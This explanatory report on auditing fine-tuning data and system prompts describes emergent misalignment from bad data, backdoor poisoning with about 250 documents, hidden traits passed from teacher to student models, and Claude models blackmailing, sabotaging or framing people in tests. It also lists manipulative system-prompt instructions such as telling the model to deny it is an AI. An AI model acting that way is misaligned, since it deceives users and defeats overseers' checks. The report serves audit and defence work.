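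Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it with other kinds of bad data. They generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to these questions and tested it on 44 unrelated or loosely related prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also harder for reviewers to spot.

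These datasets would fail a good inspection, because a security engineer could find the vulnerabilities in the code and a doctor could recognise the bad health advice. But they would pass a check by software that looks for personal data or duplicates, or by reviewers who only check that replies are clear and polite.

The amount of bad data also matters. In mixtures of right and wrong answers, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. They warn against treating these figures as safe limits, but a retailer with a few obsolete replies in its file is probably well below them. The medical dataset that Shi and colleagues examined is more troubling. Ordinary human mistakes may do less harm than deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that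 had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure answers and once with secure ones as a control. Only two of the models became consistently more misaligned with the insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all four models tested became less aligned after training on insecure code, including GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. A deployer that fine-tunes a small model therefore faces less risk from this problem, although small models do lose their refusals.

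Ordinary test questions can miss bad behaviour that a model has learned from its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with good chat examples. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format.

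### Traits with no visible trace

When one model writes training examples for another, researchers call the first the teacher and the second the student. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass a trait to its student through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, that it loved a certain animal, and then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the filtered lists, and a control copy on lists from a teacher without the instruction. For several animals, the student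 named that animal more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. The control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student whose teacher had been told it loved Trump named him in about 78%.

No reviewer would object to a list of random numbers, and software could barely tell the two teachers' lists apart. A statistical classifier trained to do so scored 0.53, which means it would pick the right list about 53% of the time when given one from each teacher.

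Subliminal learning has limits, however. It generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and for a few animals Qwen became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a common, cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training but only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. These limits may not protect a deployer, who may well use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in the live product.

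The effect also occurs with ordinary text, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano picked up traits from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite strict filtering, though only two of the five traits transferred strongly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes traits that fade only slowly when each student model becomes the teacher for the next, and cites a report of transfer between different kinds of model through ordinary text.

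The most practical evidence comes from *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, by Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026). They studied unwanted traits in a partly trained version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not eliminate these two traits, but having a different teacher model answer the same prompts did. A deployer that uses machine-written examples should therefore test the teacher as well as the text, and consider replacing a teacher that misbehaves instead of filtering its output.

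### Poisoned records

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the data, which would make large datasets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents can compromise models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of bad records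 also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference for Llama. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning a small model to use tools, though its attack needed several times as many bad records.

A percentage acceptance limit can let such an attack through. In a file of 50,000 records, 250 bad ones are 0.5%, which would pass a 1% limit. Even if a random sample included one of them, the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Tests of the model's behaviour can also miss a backdoor, because the models in these experiments behaved normally without the trigger.

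An attacker needs a way to get records into the file. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route for fine-tuning data, but say that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of planting text on the web. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive a provider's later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that some did in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A deployer's best defence is probably to trace where records come from and also restrict who can add them.

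Tampered data can make a model behave badly even without a trigger. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content, and none of the moderation systems they tried flagged them. Training on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. A simple test of the model after training would have caught the change.

Tests should use the complete training mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a team adds similar clean examples. A retailer that tests each source separately could approve all of them and still end up with a backdoored model.

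### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who can't rely on the file alone has to test the model too, and the most informative measurement is how its behaviour changed during fine-tuning. The same broad set of prompts goes to the original model and the new one:

1. **Write the prompts and set the limits before training.** The retailer needs questions about returns, but also harmful requests the model should refuse and innocent ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a wasps' nest. It should include topics far from shopping, such as health, money, personal relationships and what the model would do with power. Some of these questions should also appear in the style of the training data, because of what Dubiński and colleagues found. None of the prompts may go into the training file.

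2. **Keep the original model, and train a control if possible.** The control is a copy of the original, fine-tuned with the same settings on similar data whose answers experts have checked. It separates the effect of this particular dataset from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

3. **Test every version under the same conditions.** Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after so that it couldn't explain the difference. The retailer should use its live system prompt and then repeat the test without one. It should also test with its filters off, since they can hide a change in the model, and then with them on to see what customers would receive.

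4. **Collect several answers to each prompt.** Schreiber and Goldstein took three answers to each of 240 prompts, while Dubiński and colleagues took 100 for each of a much smaller set. Rare failures require many answers, and a fault that occurs 0.4% of the time will more often than not be absent from a batch of 100.

5. **Grade the answers without revealing which model wrote them.** A language model can do most of the grading, but people should check a sample and read the worst answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein compared two models as graders on 100 answers, kappa was 0.65, so a single automated grader isn't enough to settle a close result.

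6. **Compare the results by category.** Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware and fraud more than some others. An overall average can conceal this.

Suppose the retailer gets the following shares of unacceptable answers, from a test large enough to rule out chance:

| Prompts | Original model | Control | New model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Returns policy | 12% | 4% | 3% |
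| Harmful requests | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Unrelated topics | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Unrelated topics, in the style of the training data | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The new model is the best at its job, so a team that tested only the returns policy would release it. Its rate of unacceptable answers to harmful requests rose by four percentage points, but the control's rose by three, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning itself. Only the new model gave bad answers on unrelated topics, which suggests that something in its dataset caused them. Training a control roughly doubles the training cost, so a small team might train one only after the new model does worse than the original.

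The remedy depends on which of these problems the retailer has. If the model's refusals have weakened, the retailer can add examples of harmful requests with proper refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of these to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still far above the original model's 5.5%, and adding 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further.

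If the dataset caused the misalignment, the retailer should look for and replace bad records, but it may also be able to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Choosing the last copy without significant misalignment kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned. A provider's fine-tuning service may not offer intermediate copies. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead used a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

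Further training on good data also helps. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, but they measured this with standard questions. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-4o model further trained on 10,000 good chat examples also gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but its rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled the original code training. The whole comparison should therefore be repeated after any repair, including the prompts that resemble the training data.

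None of this will reliably find a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

### When a team trains on the test

If a team responds to failures by training the model on correct answers to similar prompts, the model's score on the same test will probably improve, but its behaviour in other situations may not.

Anthropic found that training Claude on examples of good behaviour did not reliably stop it from misbehaving. One of the company's tests puts the model in fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Including more reasoning about ethics and values in the training answers reduced the rate to about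 3%, and using a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of that set worked just as well on the test. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on it also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on a broader assessment.

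A deployer can guard against false improvement by dividing its prompts into two sets before training. The team uses one to find and repair faults, and an auditor keeps the other for the final decision. The second set should cover different topics and situations, because rewording the same questions would produce the same false improvement.

Training directly on a failure is still reasonable when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for weaknesses such as susceptibility to one specific trick for getting round a model's rules. The retailer can fix a wrong refund deadline this way, but if its chatbot has started recommending fraud, a few corrected answers about fraud are unlikely to be enough.

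## What can be learned about training data that the deployer cannot see?

Many deployers have neither the training file nor the original model, so they can't inspect the data or compare the model before and after fine-tuning. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot, for example, may know only that the vendor fine-tuned it on conversations between doctors and patients. That data could include HealthCareMagic, the dataset whose unsafe answers concerned Shi and colleagues. The hospital can read what the provider and the vendor disclose, or test the model for statistical traces of particular texts.

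### What providers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". They name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). They also state whether they trained on users' conversations and which models generated any synthetic data.

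To protect trade secrets, the template doesn't require providers to give the proportions of the training mix or list individual works. For licensed data, they need only confirm that they have licences and state what types of content the licences cover. The rule has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

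California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics that the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them.

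AB 2013 and the EU rule treat fine-tuning differently. AB 2013 covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance, so a retailer that fine-tunes its public chatbot may have to publish its own summary. Under the EU rule, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to publish a summary only if the changes make it the provider of a new model, and the summary needs to cover only the data it added. The hospital's vendor may well not have to publish an EU summary.

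xAI, the maker of Grok, is challenging AB 2013 as compelled speech that could expose its trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. The law remains in force in the meantime.

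### How much the summaries reveal

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five EU summaries as of 12 January 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

The lab gives its best grades to small, open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. Every OpenAI and Anthropic model it has graded got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades are one group's judgement, but the documents support that judgement.

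OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and doesn't specify which of its many dated versions OpenAI used. Where the template calls for a list of websites, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". OpenAI says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain the date. It answers "No" to the question about training on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, which include ChatGPT.

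Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also does not name specific websites. It describes some kinds of site and then mentions "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". In August, AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled.

The Californian disclosures can be even shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's summary as more structured and expects many other developers to base theirs on these two.

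A deployer can use some of what developers disclose about training data. OpenAI collected some of Astra's data as late as August 2026, so a high score on test questions published before then may partly reflect memorisation. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and a model can pass on its traits through the data it generates. Anthropic gives Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with less data, so a company whose customers speak them should test the model separately in those languages.

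Providers may disclose more detail under pressure from the AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But even a perfect summary of the underlying model's training data would not show the hospital what its vendor added.

### Testing for a particular text

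Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Training makes each next token in the training texts more probable, so the model tends to give those texts higher probabilities than similar texts it wasn't trained on.

Suppose the hospital downloads HealthCareMagic and wants to know whether one of its answers was in the vendor's file. It doesn't ask the chatbot to write anything. It feeds the patient's question and the doctor's answer to the model and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before it. A common way to summarise these probabilities is perplexity:

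perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*ₜ)

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A low perplexity is evidence that the text was in the training data.

A model assigning a high probability to a text is weak evidence that it trained on that text, because some text is easy to predict anyway. Almost any model will assign a high probability to "please consult your doctor". A measure called Min-K% therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, perhaps the bottom 20%. These might include an unusual dosage or a patient's misspelling, which a model is unlikely to predict unless it has trained on the text.

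For fine-tuning data, the auditor can also compare how probable the text is under the fine-tuned model and under the model that the vendor started from. A record that became much more probable after fine-tuning is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data than a stock phrase, which will be probable under both models.

### From passages to a verdict

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, turn such measurements into decisions with limits on the error rate. Their method for judging a single document has five steps:

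1. Split the document into chunks and calculate several measures for each, such as perplexity and Min-K%. A scientific paper becomes eight chunks of 1,024 tokens, while a short medical record stays whole.

2. Combine the measures into one score per chunk. A logistic regression, fitted to documents whose status the auditor already knows, determines how much each measure counts. The auditor then leaves this formula unchanged.

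3. Compare each chunk with chunks from documents known to be outside the training data. The chunk's p-value is (1 + the number of comparison chunks that score at least as high) / (the number of comparison chunks + 1).

4. Convert each p-value to cot(π*p*) and average the results to get a score for the document. This is the Cauchy combination.

5. Compare that score with the scores of a fresh set of documents from outside the training data, using the same formula as in step 3. A document that outscores all 99 comparison documents gets a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01.

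The fourth step is there because the evidence may be concentrated in one or two chunks. A p-value of 0.01 converts to about 31.8 and a p-value of 0.5 converts to 0. A paper with one chunk at 0.01 and seven at 0.5 therefore scores about 4, which stands out. A plain average of its p-values would be 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The hospital has thousands of records to check, so even a low error rate can produce many false positives. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents were in the training data, and that a test catches 15.6% of such documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would correctly flag one or two documents and wrongly flag about ten.

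Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to produce a more reliable list. The auditor chooses *q*, the tolerable share of false accusations, and sorts the *m* documents by p-value, smallest first. The auditor then finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th p-value is at most (*r*/*m*) × *q*, and lists the first *r* documents. With 100 documents and a *q* of 10%, a list of ten requires the tenth-smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less.

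A separate test compares the distribution of scores across the whole suspect collection with the distribution in the comparison documents. It then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times to measure how often chance produces as large a difference. This can detect weak evidence spread over many documents, even if no single document would be conclusive.

Niu and colleagues prove that false accusations make up at most *q* of the list on average, and that the other two tests keep to their chosen false-alarm rates. The proofs assume exchangeability, meaning that suspect documents the developer never used must be statistically interchangeable with the comparison documents. They also calculate that if a mismatch between these two groups changes the probability of any pattern of scores by at most 0.03, a false-alarm limit of 5% becomes 8%.

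### Results

The main experiments used open-weight models and texts that the researchers knew to be either in or out of the training data. The scientific papers came from The Pile, a public pre-training dataset. The team also fine-tuned one model on synthetic articles from the Cosmopedia dataset and another on 89,732 records from HealthCareMagic. They then tested collections of 30 to 100 documents, with a 10% limit on false accusations in the lists of documents flagged as training data.

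| | Scientific papers | Synthetic articles | Medical records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Model** | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| **Training documents caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate** | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| **Collections flagged, when half the documents were in the training data** | about 75–100% | 96.7–100% | 100% |
| **Training documents on the list, in the same collections** | under 10% | under a third | about 75% |

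For the scientific papers, perplexity alone caught only 4.2% at the same false-alarm rate and was barely better than guessing overall. For the medical records, the best rival method caught 29.3%. The method is therefore an advance, and it performed best on medical records, the kind of data the hospital is concerned with.

Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data are easier to detect because the model trains on them repeatedly. Repetition can't fully explain the results, since the medical records were much easier to detect than the synthetic articles, even though the team trained for only two rounds on the records and ten on the articles.

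### What can mislead the auditor

Earlier membership tests often compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it. A test can do well at this by detecting differences in date or topic, without detecting any trace of training. BookTection, one of four datasets that Niu and colleagues use, has this weakness because it treats 105 books published by 2021 as likely training data and compares them with 60 books from 2023. The other three datasets avoid it because their training and comparison texts come from the same collection.

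An outside auditor rarely has such a split. Niu and colleagues point out that texts published after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but using them brings back the difference in dates, and they leave open how to correct for it. Smaller mismatches matter too. When they filled the comparison set with long medical answers, false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in collections where a tenth of the records came from the training data.

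Access is another obstacle because the test, like Furukawa and Oprea's attack, needs token probabilities, which many services do not expose. One of the measures Niu and colleagues use also requires information about every possible next token. Their main experiments used models with fewer than seven billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest closed models even if a provider grants access.

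A positive result shows only that a collection's scores differ from those of the comparison documents, and poorly chosen comparison documents can cause such a difference. A negative result proves even less. When a tenth of a collection of synthetic articles came from the training data, the test flagged the collection only 9.1% to 26.2% of the time. When all the scientific papers in a collection came from the training data, the list included only about 11% to 13% of them. A vendor might also have rewritten the records before training, as Shi and colleagues did, which could leave a much weaker trace of the originals. The auditor can test only for texts already in hand, so a dataset that nobody suspects will go unnoticed.

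### What to ask a vendor for

The vendor has most of what the test requires, so the hospital should ask for it before signing the contract. The hospital needs the name and exact version of the original model, and permission for an auditor to obtain token probabilities from both the original and the fine-tuned model. It should also ask for an inventory of the fine-tuning data, listing sources, licences and any teacher models, and the right to read a random sample of that data under a confidentiality agreement. Other useful terms are advance notice of any retraining and a statement of whether the vendor will train on the hospital's own conversations.

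The auditor's most valuable request is that the vendor set aside a random part of its data before training and leave it out. These records have the same dates, topics and sources as the rest, so they make a nearly ideal comparison set. The size of the set matters because with 99 comparison records the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and an auditor testing a 100-document collection can't flag fewer than ten documents. With 999 records, the auditor can flag a single document. The auditor needs further records for the earlier steps, including some that the vendor used in training.

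A dishonest vendor could train on the records it claimed to have left out, which would make the rest of its training data look ordinary by comparison. It is safer for the auditor to choose which records to leave out and keep a copy of the list. The vendor could still train on those records, so the contract should also give the auditor access to the training logs.

A company that rents a closed model from a large provider probably has too little bargaining power to get any of this. It can still ask specific questions in writing. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website for training, so the retailer could ask about its own site. Answering is voluntary, and the recommendation does not cover data a vendor uses for fine-tuning.

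## What does a line-by-line review of a system prompt find?

A deployer can read every word of its system prompt, even if it never sees the model's training data. Reading the prompt can uncover faults that tests miss, such as an instruction that takes effect only when a customer tries to cancel an order. The text can also matter in court. A Shanghai court sentenced two developers of an AI companion app to prison after finding that they had written system prompts to get around the model's ethical limits.

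Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite that case in *AISPA* to argue that independent auditors should review system prompts. AISPA, short for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance, is a method for labelling each instruction in a prompt according to whether it protects users or works against them. The team applied it to 88 commercial products.

### How the labelling works

The unit of review is a span, a continuous piece of the prompt that gives one self-contained instruction. It is usually a sentence, though reviewers merge neighbouring sentences with the same intent. A span gets +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them, on each of eight dimensions that it affects. The examples here paraphrase instructions from real products:

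| Dimension | Protective (+1) | Problematic (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity transparency** | Never imply that you have a human body | Never say that you are an AI |
| **Truthfulness** | Never make things up | Ignore a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| **Privacy** | Warn users that others will see shared data | Use personal information without revealing that you have it |
| **Tool and action safety** | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command's expected output is missing, assume it worked |
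| **User agency** | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation somewhere new, unasked |
| **Unsafe requests** | Put safety rules above users' requests | Do not enforce additional content policies |
| **Harm prevention** | Respond to signs of emotional distress | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| **Fairness** | Stay polite and neutral | Consider yourself uncensored, even if you offend |

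Lin and colleagues connect each dimension to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as Article 12 for privacy. This gives the list a recognised basis, but a reviewer still has to judge whether a particular sentence helps or harms.

Reviewers skip "core logic", meaning instructions whose removal would fundamentally impair the product's intended function, such as "Use the add_memory tool to store user preferences". If that sentence also forbids storing private information, reviewers label only the prohibition.

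The review has three rounds. First, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in this study) reads each prompt eight times, once per dimension, and proposes spans, labels and reasons. The model is told to include doubtful cases, because missing a span is worse than proposing one that people later reject. Trained annotators then accept, reject or change each proposal and add spans the model missed. Finally, three experts settle the labels. A −1 stands only if all three agree, since a false accusation could damage a product's reputation.

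Suppose the retailer's system prompt has these eight lines:

| Instruction | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help customers with orders, returns and product questions. | None | Core function |
| If a customer asks, say that you are an AI. | +1 | Identity transparency |
| Look up orders with the order tool, but never show one customer's order to another. | +1 | Privacy (second clause only) |
| If you can't find the returns policy, say 30 days. | −1 | Truthfulness: the model has to guess |
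| When a customer wants to cancel, say that stock is nearly gone. | −1, −1 | Truthfulness and user agency: the claim may be false, and it applies pressure |
| Keep answers under 120 words. | None | Affects no dimension |
| Be a friend who never wants the chat to end. | Borderline | Friendly tone, or encouragement to depend on the chatbot |
| Recommend the extended warranty with every pair of headphones. | Disputed | Possibly core function |

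Lin and colleagues count each pairing of a span with a dimension as one entry, so the line about stock counts as two. The prompt has two protective entries and three problematic ones, so by their measure its balance is (2 − 3) / (2 + 3) = −20%, as low as that of any product they reviewed.

The warranty line shows a weakness in the rule about core logic. If the retailer considers selling to be the assistant's main function, reviewers would skip an instruction that could cost customers money. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about this kind of harm, which comes from the system's owner and reaches customers as fluent advice. It is also unclear what counts as core logic in technical prompts. *Imperative Interference* (2026) divides the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks and treats 34 as fixed, because removing them would break tool use or violate security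 policy. AISPA's reviewers would want to label the security rules but skip the basic tool instructions, and they would have to use judgement to tell them apart.

### What the 88 prompts contained

The final dataset has 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, 21 (23.9%) had protective instructions on all eight dimensions, and 34 (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction.

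The first figure is less reassuring than it seems because the standard is low. A line telling the model to do what the user asked and nothing more counts as protective, and few prompts lack something similar. The second figure may overstate the problem, since a narrow tool may not need every kind of instruction. Of the 21 products with full coverage, 14 were general-purpose chatbots.

More than 90% of products had protective instructions on truthfulness and user agency, but only about 60% had them on privacy or unsafe requests. Lin and colleagues call the lack of instructions on unsafe requests a genuine gap in prompt design, but a deployer may be relying on the provider's refusal training. That is riskier if the deployer has fine-tuned the model.

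Problematic instructions most often concerned user agency (18.2% of products) and truthfulness (14.8%). Some recurring instructions required coding assistants and other agents to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. Someone who chose an autonomous agent may want that, so whether such an instruction is problematic depends on what the user has agreed to.

Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of protective entries per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. But the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so protective entries per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. The five periods average only about 17 products each, so a few prompts can change these percentages considerably.

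The study also counts successive versions of a chatbot as separate products, so its 37 general-purpose chatbots share only 13 names. Comparing versions of one chatbot still shows how a single company's practice changed. xAI's Grok had six problematic entries in its second version, none in Grok-4 and two in Grok-4.2.

### Borderline instructions

The experts set aside 29 spans from 15 products as risky but not clearly problematic. Some were instructions to seem human, such as "GO WILD with mimicking a human being". Others encouraged emotional attachment, for example by telling the model never to suggest ending a conversation. A third group let users override the product's default behaviour at any time. The rest loosened limits on political or sexual content, for example by telling the model to avoid "woke" answers.

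A company can have legitimate reasons for any of these. Users may enjoy a lifelike character, and letting adults change the defaults respects their choices. Lin and colleagues conclude that many such instructions are deliberate trade-offs between usability and safety.

However, another team would find it hard to reproduce their boundary between borderline and problematic instructions. Their examples of both include instructions that lift restrictions on adult sexual content and instructions to keep a conversation from ending. The wider context of each prompt may explain the difference. If the experts had counted every borderline instruction as problematic, the share of products with at least one problematic instruction would have been between 38.6% and 55.7%, depending on how many of the 15 products already had one.

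An internal audit can settle such cases by asking who the users are and how the instruction affects them. The retailer's line about a "friend who never wants the chat to end" might do little harm to someone asking about a delivery, but it doesn't help them either, and it could harm a lonely person using the same chatbot late at night. It would be sensible to delete the line.

### How reliable are the labels?

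*AISPA* gives inconsistent figures for the size of its dataset. The abstract and conclusion give 3,249 instructions, while the results give 2,420 entries from 1,818 spans. The definition of an entry explains why there are more entries than spans, but not where the 3,249 comes from. Adding the 44 borderline entries brings the total only to 2,464, and the appendices do not account for the rest. The 3,249 may include proposals that reviewers later rejected, but that is a guess.

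The evidence that annotators agreed is also thin. Six annotators first labelled the same 20 spans, with a pairwise agreement of 0.933, and then each worked alone on a different set of prompts. Lin and colleagues do not specify whether 0.933 is a simple percentage or a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa. The distinction matters because 96.9% of the final labels are +1, and two people who assigned +1 and −1 at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time (0.969² + 0.031²).

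If 0.933 is simple agreement on +1 and −1, it is therefore no better than chance. It would be more impressive if it also covered the choice of dimension. If the 20 spans resembled the final dataset, there is a 53% chance that none of them was problematic. In that case, the exercise could not have tested whether annotators agree on what makes an instruction problematic. The experts' unanimous vote gives some protection against wrongly labelling an instruction as problematic, but they voted in a joint meeting, where one person's view can influence the others.

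In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) sorted the instructions of coding agents by function. Two of them independently coded 12,862 segments, with a kappa of 0.75, which is lower than 0.933 but much better supported.

Another concern is that a Claude model proposed the labels in a study that ranks Claude's maker, Anthropic, first. Anthropic averaged 62.3 protective entries per product and 0.1 problematic ones. The proposal template gave Claude the name of each organisation and product, and annotators saw the prompts grouped by organisation. People reviewed every proposal and could add to them, so this doesn't prove bias. But if Claude was more likely to find protective instructions in Anthropic's prompts than in others, annotators had more of them to accept. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this problem. They could test for it by repeating the first round with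 another company's model and with the names removed from the prompts.

Counting entries also favours companies that write long prompts. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, counted mentions of harmful subjects in 407 prompts and found 6,192 in Anthropic's files and 241 in xAI's. Per 10,000 words, the figures were 69.0 and 65.7, which shows how much of a gap can come from the length and number of files. The similar rates don't mean that the two companies protect users equally well, since an instruction can mention a harm in order to permit it. Length can bring real benefits too, as the products with the worst balance in *AISPA* all had prompts under 4 kilobytes.

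### Leaked prompts

All 88 prompts came from six public collections on GitHub, and many had leaked. Users often obtain a prompt by getting the chatbot to repeat it, and the chatbot may invent or omit parts.

Lin and colleagues reply that the collections' maintainers, when asked about their methods, reported extracting prompts repeatedly in separate chats to check that the text stayed the same. The team also looked for each of the 88 products in the other collections and found a match for 50. In 22 cases, more than 70% of the text overlapped. The other 38 products appeared in only one collection. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may be out of date and that products with easily extracted prompts may be over-represented.

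Patsakis and colleagues compared five leaked Claude prompts with the versions Anthropic had published. On average, the leaked files contained 76% of the published text's five-word sequences, though for one model they contained only 38%. They were also 6.6 times as long, mainly because they included instructions for using tools. So leaked prompts often reflect the published instructions fairly well, but the amount of other material varies.

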